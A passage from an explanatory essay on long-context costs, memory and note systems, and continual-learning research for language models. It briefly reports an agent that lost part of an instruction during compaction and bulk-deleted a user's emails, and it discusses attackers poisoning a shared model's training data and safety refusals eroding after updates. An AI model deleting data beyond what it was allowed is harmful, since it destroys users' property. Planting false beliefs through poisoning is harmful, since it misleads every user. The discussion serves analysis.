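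The model in the example would fill a window of 1 million tokens in ten working days. It may not need to keep everything, since people forget most of what they read and hear at work, and much of an agent's record is file listings and error messages. But then a program has to select what to leave out, often before anyone knows what will matter.

### The two costs of a long context

In standard attention, the model compares every token with all the tokens before it, so a text of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons each time the model performs the operation. One day's 100,000 tokens need 5 billion comparisons. The full six months' 12.5 million tokens need about 78 trillion, or 15,625 times as many, although the text is only 125 times as long. Starting with an empty context every morning would reduce the six-month total by a factor of 125.

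The other cost is memory. A model doesn't recompute all the earlier tokens whenever it writes a new one. It stores their keys and values, the numbers that later tokens are compared with and draw on, in a key-value cache. For each token, the cache takes up this many bytes:

$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{head size} \times \text{bytes per number}$$

The 2 stands for one key and one value. A head is one of several attention operations that run side by side in a layer, and the head size is how many numbers its keys and values contain. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads in each and a head size of 128. At the usual 2 bytes per number:

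$$2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 327{,}680 \text{ bytes per token}$$

A million tokens would therefore need about 328 gigabytes, and 12.5 million would need about 4.1 terabytes. Storing that much would take 52 graphics chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. This calculation covers only storage, and Llama 3.1 70B accepts at most 128,000 tokens.

The model's weights take up about 140 gigabytes. Each user needs a separate cache, which at this length would use 29 times as much memory as a personal copy of the weights. The argument that personal weights need too much memory therefore gets weaker as the context gets longer.

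Prices reflect some of these costs. OpenAI charges double the normal input rate for GPT-6 Astra when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, input costs $8 per million tokens when it is new and $0.20 per million when it has already been processed and cached. If an agent called the model 300 times a day with a full window of a million tokens, rereading its context from the cache would cost about $60 a day. At the same rate, a window of 12.5 million tokens, if one existed, would cost $750 a day. That may be low compared with a specialist's salary, so money alone doesn't rule out a context that holds several months of experience.

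### Cheaper forms of attention

Developers have three main ways of reducing these costs, and each gives something up.

In sparse attention, each token draws on only a few of the earlier ones. In DeepSeek's version, a small indexer scores the earlier tokens and passes on the best matches. If the indexer wrongly rejects a token, the model can't use it. An article from The New Stack, reposted on SoylentNews, points out that the indexer still has to compare every token with every earlier one. The work still grows with the square of the length, although each comparison takes less compute.

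Linear attention replaces the separate keys and values with a running total, as in von Oswald and colleagues' small networks. The total takes up the same amount of memory however long the text gets, but the key-value pairs stored in it can interfere with one another. If each key consists of 128 numbers, at most 128 pairs fit without interference. Such a model can keep the gist of a long text but is poor at recalling one exact detail among thousands.

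Compressed attention stores a shorter version of the keys and values. DeepSeek-V3, an open model from December 2024, stores 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers, or about 70 kilobytes per token in total. It would need 0.88 terabytes for the six months, about a fifth as much as Llama 3.1 70B, even though it is much larger. DeepSeek reported no loss of quality from this compression, but the cache still grows with every token.

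The company Subquadratic says its method selects relevant tokens without comparing them all, so computation and memory grow only in proportion to context length. It claims the method is 52 times as fast as standard attention at a million tokens. According to a May 2026 article on SoylentNews, no earlier alternative had been able to replace standard attention in the largest models.

### Length accepted and length used well

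A model that accepts a million tokens may still use them badly. In 2023, researchers at Stanford found that models' performance could fall by more than 30% when the important information was in the middle of a long input. Researchers call the general decline in performance as inputs get longer "context rot".

In MRCR v2, a test many developers now report results on, a model must find a particular item among several very similar ones hidden in a long conversation, such as the second of several poems on the same subject. With a million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5% and the newer Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*. Anthropic later gave 78.3% for Opus 4.6. AI Central reported 26.3% for a Gemini model with a window of the same size.

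The gain between the two Claude models suggests that developers can train a model to use long contexts much better without giving it a way to change its weights during use. But in the figures on SoylentNews, Claude Opus 4.7, the successor to Opus 4.6, scored only 32.2%, while GPT-5.5 scored 74.0%. Either the newer Claude model lost much of this ability or the developers ran the tests differently.

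Shorter contexts are easier. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*, OpenAI reported nearly 100% for GPT-5.2 on a version with four similar items and up to 256,000 tokens, which would be two and a half days of work in the example.

Finding one item is also easier than reasoning with many. The GraphWalks test fills the context with a long list of links between points in a network. In the easier task, the model names every point that links directly to a given one. In the harder task, it follows the links outwards from one point, so each step depends on the previous one. Agentpedia, a site about AI tools, gives results from Anthropic's own report on Claude Mythos 5. With a million tokens, the model scored 97.5 out of 100 on the easier task and 79.4 on the harder one, down from 91.1 with 256,000 tokens. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, fell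 from 85.9 to 68.1 on the harder task over the same increase in length.

The harder task resembles research more closely, because a researcher has to combine results that appear far apart in the record. But GraphWalks makes combining them unusually easy. Each link is stated in the same form, and the model knows from the start that the links are what matter. In a laboratory's records, the model would also have to work out which results are connected. Still, scores of about 80 at a million tokens are strong evidence that models can do more than look things up in a long context.

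There is much less evidence beyond a million tokens. The company Subquadratic reports a score of 92.1% at 12 million tokens, but it ran the test itself, and the test only measures whether a model can find pieces of information planted in the text. A model could score well and still reason poorly about the same text.

### Learning a subject from a book in the prompt

In Byrnes's thought experiment, the model has to understand an unfamiliar science well enough to criticise it and build on it, which requires more than finding and combining facts. One of the closest real tests uses Kalamang, a language of Papua with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. According to Google Cloud's *Long context*, Google put a 500-page grammar, a dictionary and about 400 translated sentences into the context of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models learned to translate from English into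 Kalamang about as well as a person who had used the same materials.

These 2024 models learned a useful amount of an almost unknown language from a book while their weights stayed fixed. This counts against the strongest reading of Byrnes's claim, that no unfamiliar subject can be learned from the context. The result still falls short of his test, because Kalamang has words, sentences and grammatical rules like the many languages in the training text, and a model can do part of the translation by looking words up in the dictionary.

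Seth Aycock and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam later tested which parts of the grammar book helped. Nearly all the benefit came from its translated example sentences rather than its explanations of grammar. The result supports Byrnes, because a textbook on a new science consists largely of explanations. But it may partly reflect the weaker models of the time, so the experiment would be worth repeating with a current model.

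*Nested Learning*, a 2025 paper by Google researchers, tested a variation in which models learned Manchu and Kalamang one after the other in context. Models using ordinary in-context learning lost much of the first language once the second was introduced. Material in the context can therefore interfere with other material even when the model can still read all of it, which would be a problem in Byrnes's sealed datacenter.

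In some newer tests, a model must work out an unfamiliar system for itself. In the Vals Science Index, models interpret biological data and run experiments to infer how a simulated system works. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra set a new record on this index, but it gives only the ranking, which doesn't show how much of the system the model understood.

A test closer to Byrnes's would use a textbook about an invented formal system with its own axioms and definitions. The testers would ask the model for theorems that are not in the book, which a proof checker could verify, and for an error they had planted in one chapter. They could then have the model write a second volume and see whether a fresh copy of the model could use both volumes to write a third. Unlike translation, this would test whether concepts accumulate.

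### How notes lose information

When the work no longer fits in the context window, a program or the model itself has to choose what to keep in it. Google Cloud lists summaries, retrieval and filters as the traditional methods, and now recommends putting everything into the context first. That advice only helps with projects that fit, so the model in the example would need another method from the eleventh day on.

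Retrieval can miss a relevant passage worded very differently from the question. This is a particular weakness for research of grade (b), where the two halves of an undiscovered connection may look unrelated. A search of old experiments will readily find those that resemble the current one, but the useful one may come from another project and use different terms.

Project files let the model save data, programs and conclusions in full, but they omit whatever the model didn't write down, and a later session may not open the right file. Models seem to be getting better at using such files. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 improves its outputs by using its own notes. *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5*, a summary of Anthropic's internal tests by the consultancy Kanerika, reports that Fable 5 gained three times as much from memory files as Opus 4.8 did. If so, the limits of notes depend partly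 on how well the model writes and reads them, and developers can train that skill.

A compacted summary can keep nearly all the information in a conversation and still be useless if it loses a small detail that affects everything else. Lee describes a woman who told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any. When the agent's software compacted the conversation, it dropped the second half of the instruction, and the agent began deleting her emails in bulk.

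Losses also add up when a long project needs repeated compaction. If a model compacted its context every million tokens, and each round preserved 95% of the details from earlier work, twelve rounds would cover the six months, and a detail from the first day would have about a 54% chance of surviving. Lee notes that developers usually try to stay well below the maximum window. If the model compacted every 200,000 tokens, it would need about 62 rounds, and the chance would fall to 4%.

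This calculation is too pessimistic for details that look important, since a model that has kept something once will probably keep it again. It may be about right for details that don't look important yet. In research, a measurement that looks like noise in the first month can turn out to be the main result in the fifth. The raw data may still be on disk, but the model won't know to go back to it if the measurement is no longer in the summary.

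Larger windows reduce the number of rounds. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* includes one company's report that its agent used fewer tokens overall after the company raised the agent's window from 200,000 to 500,000 tokens. This is plausible, because an agent that loses details has to search for them again.

### Why a growing notebook becomes expensive

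Adding notes without ever removing any avoids the losses of compaction. Farhat, Desmond and Kyrillidis (2026), in *Decoupling Memory from Context*, explain why this doesn't scale. Suppose a model solves N problems, writes a note of B tokens after each one, and reads all its notes every time. The notebook grows to N × B tokens, which is only linear growth. But the model reads the first note N times, the second N − 1 times and so on, so over the whole period it reads:

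$$B(1 + 2 + \dots + N) = \frac{BN(N+1)}{2}$$

If a model writes a 100-token note on each problem, its notebook will reach 1 million tokens after 10,000 problems and fill a current context window. By then, a model that rereads the whole notebook for each problem will have read about 5 billion tokens of notes.

Their alternative, GraphMemory, separates what the system stores from what the model reads. It stores notes in a network, with links between those that may be useful together. For each problem, a language model looks through an index of short labels and picks up to six notes. The program then follows links from these for at most two steps, stopping at 12 notes or 2,500 tokens. After the attempt, the model rates the links between the notes it used as helpful, harmful or neutral, and next time the program follows the better-rated links first. A new link has a score of 0.5, which three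 fully confident helpful ratings and one harmful one would raise to (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 0.67.

With 2,500 tokens per problem, a model working through 10,000 problems would read at most 25 million tokens of notes instead of 5 billion. But it would also have to read the index, which gets longer with each problem. If each label took ten tokens, the index would reach 100,000 tokens, and the model would have read about 500 million tokens of it in total. The model would therefore read about a tenth as much overall, but the total would still grow with the square of the number of problems. Farhat and colleagues acknowledge that the index keeps growing, and suggest replacing the language model that reads it with a search that compares notes and problems numerically.

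The table compares GraphMemory's accuracy on new problems with that of ACE, a system that gives the model its whole notebook every time. Both systems first practised on two kinds of financial problem, FORMULA and FINER, while the model's weights stayed fixed.

| Task and model | Before practice | ACE | GraphMemory |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORMULA, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70% | 85% | 81% |
| FORMULA, Qwen3.8-27B | 67–69% | 83% | 84% |
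| FINER, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 78% | 75% |
| FINER, Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | ran out of memory | 77% |

In the three cases where both systems ran, GraphMemory used 81–85% fewer tokens while building its memory. On FORMULA with Claude Haiku 4.5, this cut the estimated cost from about $157 to $24. But GraphMemory took about 1.8 times as long to answer each new question because it had to search its notes first.

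The gains over the starting scores matter more for the accumulation premise than the savings do. On FORMULA, written notes raised accuracy by 11 to 16 points on problems the model had not practised, so it gained skill without any change to its weights. On FINER the gains were small, and GraphMemory with Claude Haiku 4.5 gained nothing. The tests were small, with 200 new problems for FORMULA and 441 for FINER, and Farhat and colleagues call their results preliminary. During practice, both systems received feedback based on the correct answers, which a researcher working on an open question doesn't have.

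The results also suggest what each system loses. With Claude Haiku 4.5, ACE improved quickly at first, then levelled off or got worse as its notebook neared the 80,000-token limit. GraphMemory improved more slowly but for longer. However, the program collects ratings only for links between notes that the model has read. If a useful note has a misleading label, the model may never pick it, and the program will have little evidence that the note is useful. The information is then effectively forgotten, even though it is still stored.

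### Knowledge that nobody can put into words

Lee's objection is about knowledge that never gets into the notes, so better storage would not answer it. One of his readers traces the point to Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised the expert systems of the 1980s. Engineers built those programs from rules they wrote down after questioning specialists, and the programs could not do what the specialists had learned through practice but could not explain.

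Files of raw examples would preserve some of this knowledge. For instance, the lab of Patel's biologist could keep 200 labelled pictures of macrophages and similar-looking dots, and a model that accepts images could look at them before judging a new slide. The model might still not learn to see the difference, and the examples would take up more of the context window than a short rule.

Other knowledge is harder to store this way. An experienced scientist's sense that a project is unlikely to succeed may come from hundreds of earlier projects, most of them only half remembered. She can't pick out 200 examples to save, because she doesn't know which experiences the feeling came from. A model could only acquire that sense from her by reading something close to the full record, which again requires fitting 12.5 million tokens into a context window and using them well.

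Psychologists have measured how much of a learned skill people can pass on in words. In 1989, Robert Mathews and colleagues had people learn through practice which strings of letters followed a hidden set of rules. The learners then gave spoken instructions to partners who had not practised. The partners did better than chance but worse than the learners, so the learners could put only part of what they knew into words.

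The same design would work for language models. One copy would read the raw material and write notes, and three groups of fresh copies would then take a test. The first group would get the raw material, the second only the notes and the third neither. If they scored 80%, 65% and 50%, the notes would have carried half of what the model could learn from the material. Lee's example of a writer's style would suit this design well if the writer was not in the training data and the notes described the style without quoting it. Farhat and colleagues compared notes with no notes, and two kinds of notes with each other, but compared neither kind with the full record of practice. Lee offers only a hunch about how much is lost when notes replace the raw material.

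Such an experiment would measure only what gets lost in the handover, not the patterns that the first copy failed to notice in the raw material. Lee suspects that fixed-weight models also miss many of those patterns.

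## What happens when a trained model's weights are updated

Notes lose some of what a model could learn from the raw material, and a context window that held all the material would take a lot of compute. Training the model on the material would avoid both problems, provided the weights can keep changing without damaging what the model has already learned.

### Forgetting with two weights

Even a model with two weights can forget. Suppose it computes

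$$\text{output} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

and both weights are 1. For the input (1, 1) it answers 2, which is correct. Its developer now wants it to answer 3 for the input (1, 0). The second weight has no effect on this answer, because the model multiplies it by 0, so training changes only the first weight, from 1 to 3. The new answer is now right, but the model answers 4 for the old input.

The model can give both correct answers with weights of 3 and −1, which produce 2 for the old input and 3 for the new one. Training on the new example alone cannot reach these weights because it never changes the second weight. If we train on both examples together with a step size of 0.5, gradient descent moves the weights from (1, 1) to (2, 1), then (2, 0.5), then (2.25, 0.25), and after 20 steps they are about (2.98, −0.97). The old answer gets worse at first but recovers because training still includes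 the old example.

Replay means mixing old examples into the training on new ones. It works well, but the stock of old examples grows as the model learns more. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, add that it is hard to choose what to replay because language models go through many rounds of training for different purposes.

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to do without the old examples. A well-known method from 2017, elastic weight consolidation, estimates how much each weight mattered for earlier tasks and penalises changes to the important ones. In the two-weight model, a penalty as strong as the pull of the new example would mean minimising

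$$(3 - w_1)^2 + (w_1 - 1)^2$$

The minimum is at a first weight of 2. The model then answers 2 instead of 3 for the new input and 3 instead of 2 for the old one. A penalty that treats each weight separately can limit forgetting, but it can't bring the second weight down to −1, where it should be.

### Networks that stop learning

Besides forgetting old tasks, a network can become worse at learning new ones, which is called loss of plasticity. Sutton's group at the University of Alberta demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia et al., 2024). They trained a network to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses, then trained the same network on thousands of new pairs, one after another. The tasks did not get harder on average, so a falling score meant that the network was losing its ability to learn.

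On early tasks the network classified up to 88% of new pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task it did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers. In related experiments, many units had become inactive and others duplicated one another, so fewer were available to learn anything new.

The group's remedy, continual backpropagation, adds occasional resets to ordinary training. The program keeps a running score of each unit's usefulness, calculated by multiplying the size of its output by the total size of its outgoing weights. Every so often, it resets the least useful unit. The unit gets new random incoming weights, and its outgoing weights are set to zero so that the reset barely disturbs what the network already does. Since zero outgoing weights would give the unit a score of zero, the program protects it from another reset for a set number of updates. Resets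 are rare, with about one every 200 updates in a layer of 512 units in one experiment.

With this change, the network kept its plasticity over the 5,000 tasks. In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues added five new kinds of picture at a time to a network's training. At 100 kinds, a network trained this way with standard methods was 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch on the same pictures, a gap that continual backpropagation removed.

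A common technique that penalises large weights also preserved plasticity in the test with pairs of pictures, so preventing plasticity loss does not always require a new algorithm. The networks were far smaller than a language model, because a systematic study of large models would have cost too much. Dohare and colleagues also say plasticity loss may not occur over a small number of tasks. It is therefore a bigger concern for a model that keeps learning for years while in use than for one that its developer updates a few times.

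### Changing a small part of the model

If an update changes fewer weights, it should disturb less. To each large table of weights, W, a LoRA adapter adds the product of two thin tables, B and A:

$$W' = W + BA$$

A table of 4,096 by 4,096 contains about 16.8 million numbers. If the thin tables are 16 numbers wide, together they contain about 131,000, less than 1% as many. Lin and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison which found that a model trained with LoRA forgets less than one trained by updating all the weights, but also learns less. The model still applies the adapter to every input, including inputs unrelated to the new material.

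Lin and colleagues try to avoid this by giving new facts their own place in the network. They replaced one layer of a model with 1.3 billion weights by a memory of a million slots. For each token, the model looks up only 32 slots in each of four parallel searches. When a new fact arrives, the program trains only the slots that the fact uses heavily and that other text seldom uses. It ranks them by multiplying a slot's share of the current lookups by

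$$\log\frac{\text{background batches}+1}{\text{background batches that use the slot}+1}$$

Suppose one slot gets 2% of the lookups for a new fact but also appears in 900 of 1,000 batches of ordinary text. Another gets 0.5% of the lookups and appears in only four of the batches. The second slot scores over twelve times as high, so the program would train it first. The heavily used slot probably does something general, such as handling grammar, so changing it would affect everything else.

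The team taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, then tested it on unrelated questions from NaturalQuestions. Training all the weights cut its score on these questions by 89%, and LoRA cut it by 71%. Training 500 selected slots at a time cut it by only 11%, and the model learned the new facts at least as well. Training every slot that a fact touched, instead of only the selected ones, still caused severe forgetting. The model in these experiments had the memory from the start of its training, but *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such memories to already trained models and also reports little forgetting.

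Both studies tested facts, which it makes sense to store separately. But a new concept is useful because it changes how one understands many familiar cases. Confining an update to a few hundred rarely used slots might protect old knowledge so well that it also prevents the concept from changing that knowledge.

### Learning from a copy that has seen the answer

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce an expert's answers word for word. These answers may be very different from anything the model would write, so imitating them can require large changes. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the model's ability to learn from its context to avoid this. Their method, SDFT, has three steps:

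1. One copy of the model, the student, gets a question and writes its own answer.
2. Another copy, the teacher, gets the same question together with an expert's answer. At each token of the student's text, it calculates how likely each possible next token is.
3. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's.

The teacher is often much better than the student. On one test of choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, solved 42% of the problems by itself and all of them with an expert's example in its context. With the example, its predictions were still about twice as close to the original model's as a fine-tuned model's were. The student can therefore learn from the teacher without changing much.

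Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning in sequence. The model kept its earlier skills as it learned new ones with SDFT, but with ordinary fine-tuning each skill declined once training on the next began. They also taught the model about natural disasters from 2025, which were too recent for its original training. It answered 89% of questions completely correctly after SDFT and 80% after fine-tuning. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed international aid that year, it scored 98% after SDFT and 80% after fine-tuning.

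SDFT depends on how well the model learns in context. On the chemistry questions, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a model of 3 billion weights, but four points better with 7 billion and seven points better with 14 billion. Larger models could gain more if this trend continues, but nobody has shown that it does. SDFT also takes about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning and doesn't fully prevent forgetting. The student model sometimes begins an answer with "Based on the text..." when it has no text, because the teacher it learned from had one.

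The main limitation of SDFT for research is that it needs expert demonstrations. It can move a known skill into the weights, but nobody can demonstrate a discovery that has not been made yet. A model could in principle use its own successful work as the demonstration, but something would have to verify that the work was successful.

### Models that design their own updates

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system that trains a model to write its own training material. The model reads a passage and writes out some of its implications. SEAL trains an adapter on that text, then asks the model questions about the passage without showing it. If the answers improve, reinforcement learning rewards the model for the text it wrote. Over many rounds, the model learns to write better training material.

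This raised accuracy on questions about the passages from 33.5% to 47.0%. The model's own text worked better than text written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, so how good training material is seems to depend on which model is being trained. In a second test, a small Llama model chose how to train itself on visual puzzles from ARC-AGI. Its choices led to correct answers 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before reinforcement learning. However, this test used only eight puzzles, which Zweiger and colleagues had selected because the model could solve them with suitable training.

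SEAL's reward depends only on how well the model learns the current passage, not on whether it keeps earlier ones. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, changed this. In their system, SCoL, the model reads a passage and names up to ten of its 28 layers to update. During its training, the program tries ten different selections. It rewards those that help with the new passage and penalises those that make answers about earlier passages worse. Wang and colleagues then gave Qwen2.5-7B 100 passages in sequence and compared several methods:

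| Method | Accuracy just after each update | Accuracy on earlier passages at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 28.17% | 28.17% |
| SEAL's procedure, repeated | 13.70% | 1.30% |
| Always updating the last ten layers | 28.78% | 20.10% |
| SCoL without the penalty for forgetting | 34.30% | 14.64% |
| SCoL | 35.40% | 20.46% |

SCoL retained far more of the earlier passages than SEAL did. But a model that had never seen the passages answered 28.17% of the questions correctly from general knowledge, so after 100 updates SCoL's model did worse on questions about the earlier passages than it would have with no updates. Always choosing the last ten layers preserved almost as much as SCoL did, so most of SCoL's advantage over that rule was in learning new passages.

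### Weights generated while reading

All these methods train the model on each new piece of material, which takes time. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) replaces this training with a single calculation by a second network, called a hypernetwork, that has been trained on many documents. The hypernetwork takes the values that a language model computes while reading a document and turns them into an adapter. With the adapter, the model can answer questions about the document without having it in the context.

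For Gemma 2 2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, the hypernetwork produced an adapter in less than a second. Ordinary training took 40 seconds even when it used the exact test question, and over 100 seconds when a model first had to write practice questions. On SQuAD, a standard reading test, the model with the adapter reached 82.5% of the score it achieved with the passage in its context. The hypernetwork was trained on at most 256 tokens at a time, but the model could still recall a number hidden among 40,000 tokens, five times what fits in its context window.

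Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizer*, scaled the idea up to DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights. They first trained most of their hypernetwork on small models, which takes less compute, then adapted it to the large one. Given the correct preceding text, the model predicted the next token of a new document correctly 84.9% of the time with the adapter and 63.4% without it. This measures how well the model continues the document, not whether it can reason with the contents. Devine and colleagues work for Interval, the company developing the system.

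Each document gets its own adapter and the original weights never change, so the original model neither forgets nor accumulates anything. In both systems, a longer document needs a larger adapter because the program processes the document in chunks and joins the results. Such an adapter is more like a compact set of notes than like the brain's slow store.

Some architectures update some of their weights as the model reads. Titans, a design by Google researchers, contains a small memory network that updates its own weights, with larger changes when the text is surprising. Hope, from the *Nested Learning* paper, develops this into a system whose parts update at different speeds. End-to-end test-time training keeps training part of the network to predict the text it is reading, starting from weights that developers have prepared for such updates. In the simplest version of these designs, the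 model returns to its original weights for each new text, so the changing weights replace part of the context but don't carry learning from one session to the next. Slow-changing parts like those in Hope could carry learning between sessions.

### Twenty facts in sequence

In July 2026, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues tested whether a model can learn a few facts one at a time (*Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*). They invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion weights, on one fact, merged the update into the weights, and moved on to the next until they had written twenty.

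Two marking schemes distinguished reciting a fact from using it. One question was whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen, which is far colder than −10 °C. A model that replied only that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C got credit under lenient marking, but strict marking required the conclusion that the vessel would melt. The difference between the two scores shows how often the model could state the fact but not apply it.

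When training repeated one sentence in two formats, the difference was 26 to 28 percentage points. It fell to 3 or 4 points when the model trained on 24 varied examples, which reworded the fact, asked questions about it, worked out its consequences and contrasted it with common knowledge. Varied rewordings and simple questions consistently helped the model apply the fact, even without worked consequences, while eight times as much repetition did not. The model therefore seems to need training on many different presentations of a fact before it can use it.

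The gap was even larger after the model had trained on all twenty facts. Under strict grading, it correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen when it had seen each fact as a repeated sentence, and 46% when it had seen each fact in varied examples. For a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

One might expect the varied examples to help because they stored each fact more firmly. To check, O'Neill and colleagues wrote one fact, followed it with ten others, and varied the training for each separately. These are the percentages of questions about the first fact that the model still answered correctly:

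| Training for the first fact | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sentence | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

How the model learned the first fact made no clear difference, but how it learned the later ones did. This may be partly because training on one repeated sentence changed the weights more than training on varied examples, and the experiment did not control for that difference.

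Many of the forgotten facts had left traces. In 54 cases where the model failed every question about a fact, it still assigned the sentence stating that fact a higher probability than it had originally. Typically, 69% of the increase from training remained. About 69% of the wrong answers in these cases contained material from a later fact. The model had apparently answered with a newer fact without erasing the earlier one, although O'Neill and colleagues did not show that the earlier one could be recovered.

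The updates also damaged other abilities. Even with varied examples, accuracy on 100 questions, mostly on mathematics and general knowledge, fell from 81.0% to 62.3% after training on the twenty facts.

The test was harsh in some ways. The models were small, and the training left out the standard protection against forgetting, which is to mix in old material. Most of the facts also contradicted what the model already knew. But this last condition makes the test more relevant to research, where important findings often conflict with accepted knowledge. The result also fits the revised theory of complementary learning systems, in which the brain learns slowly when new information conflicts with old.

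The study also found that self-distillation preserved fewer earlier facts than ordinary fine-tuning on varied examples. When a teacher copy that had seen the fact corrected the student's own answers, the model kept 27% to 31% of earlier facts, depending on the version, compared with 46% for ordinary fine-tuning. It kept only 13% when it trained on the teacher's answers. Shenfeld and colleagues had found self-distillation superior, but the two studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict. The model here had 4 billion weights, close to the size at which SDFT also did worse in Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, and the teacher saw only a bare statement of the fact instead of a full expert answer.

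### Lampinen's argument that the field chose the wrong problems

In his May 2026 essay on the blog Infinite Faculty, Lampinen argues that researchers spent too long on forgetting in small networks. The two-weight model helps to explain why size might matter. When a linear model takes a training step on a new example, its answer to an old one changes by

$$\text{step size} \times \text{error} \times (x_{\text{old}} \cdot x_{\text{new}})$$

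The last term multiplies the two inputs number by number and adds the results. It is 1 for (1, 1) and (1, 0), so the old answer changes, but 0 for (0, 1) and (1, 0), so the old answer stays the same. Most pairs of inputs overlap considerably when each has only two numbers, but with thousands of numbers, two randomly chosen directions hardly overlap. Lampinen cites a similar finding for real networks, where the updates for different tasks interfere less with one another when the network is wider.

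He also points out that developers train language models in stages, first on general text, then on examples of good answers, then by reinforcement learning. If each stage largely destroyed what the model had learned in the previous one, the result would be useless. Models that start with broad training forget less than those trained from scratch, and this advantage grows with model size. He adds that much apparently forgotten knowledge remains in the network and a little retraining can recover it, much as the forgotten facts in O'Neill and colleagues' work left traces.

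He says loss of plasticity is also less general than it seems. Some researchers blame the abrupt task changes in the experiments, since gradual changes may be less harmful. He says several common techniques help, including layer normalization, which keeps the values inside a network within a steady range. Dohare and colleagues found that normalization made the problem worse in their tests, but they agree with him that keeping weights small helps.

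These arguments show that large models can survive a lot of further training, but not that they can safely take in one fact after another from daily use. Developers choose the data for each stage carefully and train on a lot of it at once, while O'Neill and colleagues trained on twenty narrow topics in sequence. Lampinen himself says that scale has reduced interference without eliminating it. The obvious next step is to repeat the twenty-facts study on much larger models, with and without replay.

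Lampinen thinks the neglected problem is cumulative learning, in which each thing learned makes the next easier to learn. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns another one faster, and the new concept may improve her understanding of the old ones. He considers this the weakest part of continual learning in current models. They have trained on an enormous number of tasks, yet they do not learn an entirely new field as efficiently as one might hope.

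This problem bears much more directly on the accumulation premise than forgetting does, because a system that preserved everything perfectly could still fail to build one concept on another. None of the update methods described above has passed a direct test of this ability. Shenfeld and colleagues, for example, showed that a model kept its earlier skills while learning new ones, but did not show that the earlier skills helped it learn the new ones. A suitable experiment would teach a model ten related topics in sequence and measure whether it needed fewer examples to learn the tenth than a copy that had skipped the first nine.

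Updates that never overlap can neither damage nor help one another. A method that stores every new item separately may therefore prevent forgetting but make cumulative learning harder.

Lampinen sees two possible ways forward. One is to combine existing methods, so that a model writes notes, retrieves them and later trains on them. The other is to remove the sharp boundary between learning in context and learning in the weights, since the brain's learning systems overlap on timescales from milliseconds to a lifetime. He also warns against assuming that continual learning is necessary for any particular goal. A mathematician may learn a new field more efficiently than a language model, but Lampinen thinks models can still reach new insights and have recently appeared to do so.

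### Why developers still ship fixed weights

Dennis and colleagues found that the major platforms do not update weights for individual users. However, a company could update a shared model between announced releases, and users would find this hard to detect.

One reason to keep weights fixed is that shared weights are cheaper to run than personal ones. This is a stronger argument against giving each user a complete copy of the model than against all personal learning, because adapters make personal weights much less expensive. In one test with a very long document, Doc-to-LoRA's version of Gemma 2 2B needed less than 50 megabytes of extra memory to answer, while the model itself takes up about 5 gigabytes. A computer could keep one copy of the main weights and add each user's adapter as needed.

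Updating shared weights avoids the extra copies but creates a privacy problem. If a model learned from one person's conversation, it might reveal something from it to another person. Deleting the information afterwards would be difficult because a fact in the weights, unlike a note in a database, is spread across many numbers that the model also uses for other things. The traces in the twenty-facts study show that a model can stop answering questions about a fact without losing it entirely. O'Neill and colleagues also cite research from 2024 that recovered supposedly deleted facts by rephrasing the question or examining the network's internal values.

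People could also deliberately teach a shared model false things. O'Neill and colleagues taught a small model that a metal melts when it gets colder, using only 24 examples. An attacker who could get similar examples into the training data might plant a false medical claim or a preference for some product, which would then reach every user. Developers could filter the training data, but a filter that rejected everything contradicting current knowledge would also reject real discoveries. Personal adapters would confine most of the damage to the person who supplied the false material.

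Finally, Choi and others warn that safety tests may not stay valid once the weights change. The 19-point fall in general accuracy after twenty small updates shows how quickly a model can move away from the version its developer tested. That experiment measured knowledge and reasoning, not safety, but models also learn in training to refuse dangerous requests, and they could lose that behavior in the same way. Developers could repeat the most important tests after each update and restore the previous weights if the model failed. This would be manageable for one shared model updated weekly, but much harder for millions of personal models updated daily.

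## Context and weight updates compared on the same tasks

A model loses little by having its weights fixed if context and notes can replace weight updates. In 2026, several groups tested this by giving one model the same tasks with its past work either in the context window or trained into its weights, and their results conflict.

### Separating learning from starting ability

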